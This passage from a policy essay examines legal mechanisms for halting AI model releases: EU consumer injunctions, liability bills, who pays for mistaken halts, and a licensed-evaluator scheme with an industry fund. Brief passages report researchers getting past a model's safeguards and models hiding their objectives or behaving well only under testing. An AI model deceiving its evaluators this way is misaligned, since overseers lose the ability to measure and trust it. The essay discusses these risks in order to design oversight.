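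The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the order the next day, four days before the training was due to start. EU data-protection law lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The judges provisionally thought Meta met that test because it needed very large amounts of data, was using only posts that were already public, and let users object or make their posts private. The Irish regulator that supervises Meta had reached a similar view.

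The centre lost, but it got an answer before the irreversible step, while Florida and the NAACP had gone weeks or months without one. It had a fixed date and a statute that plainly applied. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because the foundation had waited too long for its case to be urgent.

Consumer groups across the EU can bring such cases under the Representative Actions Directive of 2020. Each member state designates "qualified entities", which can ask a court to stop a business from breaking any of a long list of EU laws if the violation harms or may harm consumers collectively. They can seek provisional and final orders, and do not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the business was careless.

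To sue in another member state, an entity must be a nonprofit that has worked publicly on consumer protection for at least a year and is independent of businesses with an economic interest in the case. These rules would keep out rival developers and most pranksters, much as the way safety representatives are chosen does in Sweden.

The AI Act is on the directive's list, so a consumer body could in principle ask a judge to hold back a model whose developer had skipped a safety evaluation that the act requires. The judge could compare what the law required with what the company had done, as the court did with NIH's review in *Heckler*, without predicting a disaster. Developers would probably object that, under the act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Until a court decides that point, it is uncertain whether the directive gives outsiders any power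 over the most capable systems.

### A right to sue after the disaster

New American legislation could give the nonprofits the legal claim they have had to piece together from older law. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a model bill for legislators to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful models would be strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

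Victims could sue individually or as a class without proving negligence or a defect, and state attorneys general could seek penalties. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by versions other people had altered.

The institute's summary of the bill mentions no power to halt anything. The bill's special liability begins only after a catastrophe has happened, so someone who feared one would have no claim under the bill to support a preliminary injunction. This is Rule 2 with an easier burden of proof, and it is meant to make developers careful by threatening them with damages.

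The threat of liability is weakest for the worst disasters, because even the richest developer cannot pay damages that exceed what it is worth. Strict liability would improve on present law for smaller catastrophes, which a developer could pay for. But when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, someone still needs the power to stop the release.

### Who would pay for a mistaken halt

| Case | Security before a preliminary halt | Who bears the loss if the halt was wrong |
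|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofits in San Francisco** | An undertaking, which the judge must require | The nonprofits up to the stated amount, and the developers above it |
| **Florida against OpenAI** | A bond only if the judge wants one | OpenAI, if the judge waives the bond |
| **Users against the alleged slowdown deal** | None, because the companies halted themselves | The companies, which would also owe their users damages if the deal was illegal |
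| **Consumer centre in Cologne** | At the judge's discretion | The consumer centre, for the whole loss |
| **The institute's model bill** | None, because it provides for no halt | Nobody |

The consumer centre faced the greatest financial risk, because under Germany's strict liability it could have owed Meta the full cost of the delay. It still applied for the order, so strict liability does not deter every nonprofit, though one case cannot show how many others it deterred. The court refused the order, so the centre never learned how much a delay to Meta's training would have cost.

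The rules on security put the heaviest burden on the plaintiffs with the least money. Florida, which faces the least risk, can spread a loss over millions of taxpayers, while the four nonprofits might not survive an undertaking large enough to protect even one of the developers they are suing. Florida's voters would also bear little of the harm from a needless halt, because most of OpenAI's users live elsewhere. This weakens the usual defence of the rules, which is that an attorney general acts for the public and answers to voters.

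## What the cases imply for a stop right over AI developers

The 2026 lawsuits are the most recent of the cases in which someone stopped, or tried to stop, another's activity. The table compares all of the cases on the five design questions.

| | Who may stop | On what showing | For how long | Who reviews | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feedlot in Arizona** | A neighbour, through a court | A nuisance, proved at trial | For good | An appeal court | The neighbour, mistake or not |
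| **US preliminary injunction** | Anyone with a legal claim | Likely success and irreparable harm | Until judgment | The judge and appeal courts | The applicant, usually up to the bond |
| **Collider suits** | Nobody managed to | The courts never decided | No halt | An appeal court | Nobody, without a halt |
| **Environmental citizen suits** | Anyone with a personal stake, after notice | A breach of an environmental law | Until the company complies | The courts | Usually the company |
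| **English ship arrest** | A creditor with a maritime claim | Two forms in order | Until the owner gives security or a court rules | A court, afterwards | Usually the shipowner |
| **US seizure of trade secrets** | The secret's owner | Eight findings by a judge | A hearing within seven days | The same court | The applicant, if the seizure was "wrongful" |
| **Generic drugs, Canada** | The patent holder | A lawsuit filed in time | Up to 24 months | A court | The patent holder |
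| **Generic drugs, US** | The patent holder | A lawsuit filed in time | Up to 30 months | A court | The generic firm |
| **Swedish safety stop** | A chosen representative | Immediate and serious danger | Until the inspectorate decides | The inspectorate | The employer |
| **Copyright takedown** | Anyone acting for the copyright owner | A sincere belief | 10 to 14 business days after an objection | Often nobody | The uploader |
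| **Order to Anthropic, June 2026** | The US government | No published standard | 19 days | No court ruled | Anthropic and its customers |
| **2026 suits against AI developers** | Nonprofits and states, through a court | A breach of general law | No halt by mid-November | The courts | Depends on the security |

Only the Canadian drug rules let a halt start without a judge and hold the party that sought it fully liable if it loses, as the proposal would. The companies that seek these halts are rich and can profit from the delay, so their behavior is a poor guide to how a nonprofit laboratory would act.

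The quickest halts all begin before a judge has weighed the merits, but most are limited in some other way. A shipowner can usually get an arrested ship released by offering security, and Swedish unions choose who may order work to stop. Copyright takedowns have few limits, and careless notices are common. Halts that need a judge's approval often come too late when a release is only days away, although the court in Cologne ruled in time.

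The cases also differ in whom the party seeking the halt is protecting. Webb wanted to sell its remaining lots, and Wyeth wanted to keep its sales. A company with that much to gain may well risk having to pay compensation. Safety representatives and environmental groups act largely for other people, and they seldom pay compensation for their mistakes, though the consumer centre in Cologne might have had to. An outsider who halted a dangerous model would also be acting mostly for other people, which makes full liability hard to sustain.

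### A stopper with a thousandth of the stake

Suppose halting a release would cost its developer $500 million and remove a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion loss. On average, the halt would prevent $1 billion of harm, twice its cost, so it would be worth making.

The only outsider able to halt the release would bear a thousandth of the harm, or $100 million. The release has a 1% chance of causing that harm, so a halt saves the outsider $1 million on average. If the outsider must repay the developer in full the other 99% of the time, it expects to owe $495 million and will therefore never call the halt.

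Brooks and Schwartz would make plaintiffs reimburse the party they stop, so that plaintiffs face "the proper marginal costs and benefits" of stopping it. An outsider who halts an AI developer faces the whole cost of the halt but only a thousandth of the benefit. Reducing its liability to a thousandth of the cost would make its share of the cost equal to its share of the benefit.

As before, a halt is worth making when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, where *p* is the chance of disaster, *H* the harm and *D* the cost of a needless halt. An outsider that bears a share *s* of the harm and owes *L* if it is wrong will call the halt when *spH* > (1 − *p*)*L*. The two conditions match if *L* = *sD*, which is $500,000 here. The outsider then expects to owe $495,000 and gain $1 million, so it calls the halt.

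| What the outsider owes if it is wrong | Chance of disaster above which it will halt |
|---|---|
| **$500 million** | 83% |
| **$5 million** | 4.8% |
| **$500,000** | 0.5%, the right level |
| **$50,000** | 0.05% |

In practice, nobody can measure *s*. An insurer might estimate its own exposure, but a charity may care about strangers as much as about its members. If the charity counted the whole $100 billion as its own loss, a $500,000 charge would barely restrain it. The correct liability would then be the full $500 million, which the charity could not pay.

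The outsider also has to find the danger first. It gains $505,000 on average before paying for any tests, so it has no financial reason to run tests that cost more than that. Even with the right liability, someone else may have to pay for the testing, and someone else must bear the other $499.5 million if the halt proves needless.

### What a month's halt would cost

Published revenue gives some idea of whether $500 million is realistic. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

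| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Average monthly revenue, third quarter** | $5.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| **Average monthly revenue, second quarter** | $3.9 billion | about $2.2 billion |
| **Increase for each month between them** | $600 million | about $370 million |

If a halt took everything offline for a month, Anthropic could lose $5.7 billion in sales. If its expenses stopped too, it would lose only the month's profit, which is about $850 million at the quarter's adjusted profit margin of 15 percent. The true loss would lie between those figures, probably nearer the higher one, because the company has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. It would owe much of that whether or not anyone was using its models.

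Holding back one new model should cost much less, since the older models stay on sale. The last line of the table gives a crude estimate of the loss, which assumes that a month's delay costs the company one month's growth. The invented $500 million falls between the two companies' figures. The estimate may overstate the loss, since growth has causes besides new models, but a developer whose customers leave for a rival could lose more.

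The June halt did not stop Anthropic from growing. Nolan puts its revenue growth for that quarter at about 144 percent. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order came, so few customers can have depended on it yet.

### Who could bear the rest

The simplest answer is to cap what the stopper owes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that American law already caps liability for nuclear accidents at the most insurance the industry can obtain, but that the cap does not limit the actual harm. A cap for stoppers has the same weakness, because the developer would still lose $500 million and would recover only $500,000.

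An insurer could cover the larger sum, but only if it rarely had to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, which is enough to cover a halt costing $500 million but not the $100 billion disaster. It should therefore be easier to insure against needless halts than against the disasters that halts are meant to prevent.

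The difficulty is the premium. If the outsider owed money whenever the model proved safe, an insurer would expect to pay on 99 of every 100 halts like this one and would have to charge at least $495 million per halt. If the outsider owed money only for unreasonable halts, and a tribunal found one in fifty unreasonable, the average payout per halt would be $10 million. An insurer could sell that policy, but the premium would still be ten times the outsider's gain, so someone else would have to buy it.

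Charging stoppers only for unreasonable halts leaves most of the cost with developers. A hundred halts like the one in the example would cost $50 billion and prevent, on average, one $100 billion disaster. Developers whose models were safe would bear $49.5 billion of that cost despite having done nothing wrong. Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, could survive a $500 million loss, but a start-up with one model might not.

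Developers could share these losses through a fund. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for disasters, in which the leading AI companies would insure one another through a not-for-profit insurer they own. If a disaster bankrupted the company responsible, the rest of the industry could cover what it still owed the victims. According to the paper, this would encourage developers to police one another.

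The same kind of fund could repay developers for needless halts. At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $108 billion a year. A levy of half a percent of that would raise $540 million from those two companies alone, enough to cover one $500 million halt a year. The fund could charge more to companies whose models had proved dangerous, as car insurers charge more to drivers who crash, because careful developers would otherwise object to paying for halts that careless ones attract.

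Full repayment also gives a company less reason to settle a doubt before release, even if $1 million of testing would do it, because the fund will pay for the delay. Taxpayer money might make this worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses "charity hazard", in which people protect themselves less because they expect a rescue, and notes that American administrations of both parties increasingly see AI companies as critical to national security. A tribunal could reduce the award to any developer that helped cause its own loss, as Finnish and Canadian judges can.

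The law could also rely less on money and more on careful selection of who may call a halt. A public body would license a few evaluators and withdraw the licence from any that called careless halts. The records of Swedish safety representatives and YouTube's approved copyright owners suggest that selection can restrain people who pay nothing for mistakes. Developers have accepted part of this idea. Perez notes that in September Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

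But if only a few organisations can order a halt, they will miss things, and they may grow too friendly with the companies they inspect. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AISI and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon still found a way past them within days. So licensed evaluators would need to take evidence from anyone and act on it.

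Most of these ideas already appear in some proposal. The online forum commenter paired halts with compensation, and *Victim Pays Damages to Tortfeasor* would sometimes put the halt first. Perez would let a public agency order computing providers and model-hosting services to interrupt dangerous activity. Each order would give reasons and name who may certify that it is safe to restart. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting a model down might disrupt critical infrastructure. No published proposal appears to combine an outsider's power to halt a developer with an industry fund that repays the developer.

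### Proving that a halt was right

Whoever pays, someone must decide whether the halt was wrongful, and a halt that prevents a disaster looks much like a needless one, because in both cases the developer loses $500 million and no disaster happens. The evaluator's track record doesn't help much. If an evaluator calls ten halts, each over a real 1 percent risk of disaster, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of the ten models would have caused one. Critics would then count ten false alarms, even though every halt was justified.

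This problem is worst for outsiders with strong evidence. Suppose a tribunal recognises only half of the dangerous models. If an outsider halts a model that has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, the outsider's chance of having to pay compensation rises only from 99 to 99.5 percent. If the model has an even chance of being dangerous, the chance of having to pay rises from 50 to 75 percent.

A tribunal can avoid much of the difficulty by judging the halt on the evidence available at the time, as the snail darter case suggests. It can also ask whether another laboratory could reproduce the finding, which someone can check during the halt only if the developer keeps the exact model that the evaluator tested. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the weights and operating data when the government orders a stop, and Perez found no other proposal that would.

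Repeating the test works better for some dangers than for others. A laboratory can repeat a test of whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but showing that a model would not deceive its developer is harder, because the model might behave well only during the test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". When the danger is deception, passing a second test is therefore weaker evidence that the first halt was needless.

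### Stoppers who gain from the halt, and stoppers who cannot pay

A cap that suits a nonprofit would let a rival profit from a halt. If a rival picked up 40 percent of the halted developer's lost sales, it would gain $200 million in revenue and owe at most $500,000. The cap should therefore cover only stoppers with no financial interest in the halt. A rival should owe the developer's whole loss and also give up whatever it gained.

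Rivals could get round this by paying a nonprofit to act for them, so stoppers would have to disclose who funds them. The European Union's independence rule for consumer bodies would be a sensible model. Judging stoppers' motives would be less reliable. One court found the Pentagon's supply-chain label for Anthropic retaliatory, but a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the label in September, according to Nolan. If judges struggle to settle a dispute that public, they will find it hard to establish why a small nonprofit called a halt.

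Foreign governments are harder to deter. A state that wants its own developers to catch up might think a month's delay worth $500 million, and a court might never collect the money. Foreign states should not hold a stop right. Rival developers probably should not either, even though their researchers may be among the people best able to find a flaw. Both could still send evidence to a licensed evaluator, which would have to reproduce it before calling a halt. Anyone who knowingly supplied false evidence should be liable for the resulting loss.

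A stopper with no money poses the opposite problem, because it has nothing to lose from a wrongful halt. In the worked example, a group with assets of $50,000 would halt a release over a 0.05 percent chance of disaster, a tenth of the level at which a halt becomes worthwhile. Requiring a $500,000 deposit would correct this but exclude most residents' groups. Those groups, too, could take their evidence to an evaluator that had already posted a deposit. The evaluator also has a licence to lose, without which it would get no more paid work of this kind.

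A developer might offer early access only to evaluators that agree by contract to cover its losses. The model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that force others to indemnify a leading AI developer. A law creating a stop right would need a similar clause and should also prevent evaluators from signing the right away.

### When a halt helps a less careful developer

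Halting one developer may send its customers to another with weaker safeguards. In the example, if this shift raised the second developer's chance of causing the same disaster by 0.6 percentage points, the halt would reduce the total risk by only 0.4 points. It would then prevent $400 million of harm on average at a cost of $500 million.

The size of that effect depends on how long the halt lasts and what else is available. Few businesses will rebuild their software around another model because of a three-week delay, but more might during a six-month one. When equally capable weights are already public, holding back one more set may achieve little. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June, and a reviewing panel should have to consider it by asking what the release would let people do that they cannot do already.

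A stop right could also penalise openness. Outsiders can gather good evidence only about the models they can examine, so a developer that let evaluators in would face more halts than one that kept them out. To prevent this, the law would have to make access a condition of release for every developer above a certain size. Perez likewise wants independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop requires. An access requirement would still not bind developers abroad, and their governments might refuse to cooperate. The argument for a domestic halt is weakest when a foreign competitor is about to publish a model with the same capability.

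### A planned release, hour by hour

One plausible scheme would combine licensed evaluators, short halts and an industry fund. The Monday release shows how it might work. The laboratory has its pathogen result on Friday, and the company plans to publish the weights at 9 am on Monday.

The laboratory is one of several that a public agency has licensed. The fund pays for its tests, so its income does not depend on the company. It has had access to the model for 30 days, the longest that the government's voluntary testing framework allows officials before a model goes to other partners. It has also posted a $100,000 deposit, which is 1 percent of the $10 million that a three-week halt would cost the company. The formula sets that percentage for a laboratory that would bear 1 percent of the harm.

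| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Friday, 10 am** | The laboratory repeats its test, tells the company and asks it to postpone the release. The company refuses. |
| **Friday, 2 pm (hour 0)** | The laboratory sends a signed notice to the company and the agency. The halt begins. |
| **Friday, 3 pm (hour 1)** | The agency confirms that the notice is genuine and the deposit is in place. |
| **Friday, 6 pm (hour 4)** | The company receives the full evidence in confidence. |
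| **Saturday, 2 pm (hour 24)** | The company replies with its own tests and an estimate of its losses. |
| **Sunday, 2 pm (hour 48)** | A panel of one judge and two independent scientists hears both sides. |
| **Sunday, 8 pm (hour 54)** | The panel lifts the halt or extends it for up to 21 days. |
| **Monday, 9 am (hour 67)** | The company publishes the weights if the panel has lifted the halt. |
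| **Monday, 2 pm (hour 72)** | The halt ends by itself if the panel has not ruled. |

The notice must meet the standard suggested in *Heckler* and name a test that can settle the question within 21 days. The agency checks the signature because a forged notice could stop a release as effectively as a real one. Perez raises the same concern about stop commands for AI agents.

Under the halt, the company may not publish the model's weights or give copies to anyone new, but it can go on testing the model and training others. A similarly narrow stop took place in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's highest category of cyber risk. According to Perez, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, while development continued.

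On Sunday the panel asks whether the evidence is sound enough to justify a second test, whether the release would add to what people can already download, and how much the delay would harm the company and the public. It does not have to decide whether the model is dangerous. On the figures in the original example, the benefits of the halt far outweigh the harm, so the panel extends it for 21 days.

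The 72-hour limit is the riskiest part of the design. If the panel failed to meet before the 72 hours ran out, the company could publish a dangerous model, and nobody could recall it. But without the limit, a slow panel could turn a weak notice into a halt of several months. The agency would have to keep panel members on call, including at weekends.

A second laboratory now repeats the test, and a third compares the model's answers with those of models already in circulation. They report by the end of the third week, and the panel rules on the money:

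| What the panel finds | The release | The company's $10 million loss | The first laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Waits until a safer version passes the same test | The company bears it | Gets its deposit back |
| **The danger is not real, but the first test was sound** | Goes ahead | The fund pays | Gets its deposit back |
| **The first test was careless** | Goes ahead | The fund pays, using the deposit | Loses its deposit |
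| **The laboratory knew its evidence was false** | Goes ahead | The fund pays, then recovers the money from the laboratory | Loses its deposit and its licence |

The company therefore recovers its loss whenever the model proves safe, even if the halt was reasonable, but the laboratory pays only if it was careless or dishonest. Under the formula, the laboratory would lose its deposit after every needless halt. But its real share of the harm can only be guessed, and an evaluator that had to pay for honest mistakes might not report the next danger.

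Suppose the second laboratory finds that the model's help was no better than a textbook's, and that the first test was competent but used too few questions to show this. The company publishes the weights that day. Within 30 days the fund advances half the company's documented costs, such as idle staff and broken contracts. The panel then has six months to settle the rest of the claim, including any lost sales, using the five questions from the Canadian drug cases.

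Even twenty needless halts a year at this price would cost the fund $200 million, less than 0.2 percent of what Anthropic and OpenAI together earn a year at their current rate. The people waiting to use the free weights would get no compensation. There could be thousands of them, each with a small loss that would be expensive to prove, so the panel can protect them only by keeping the halt short.
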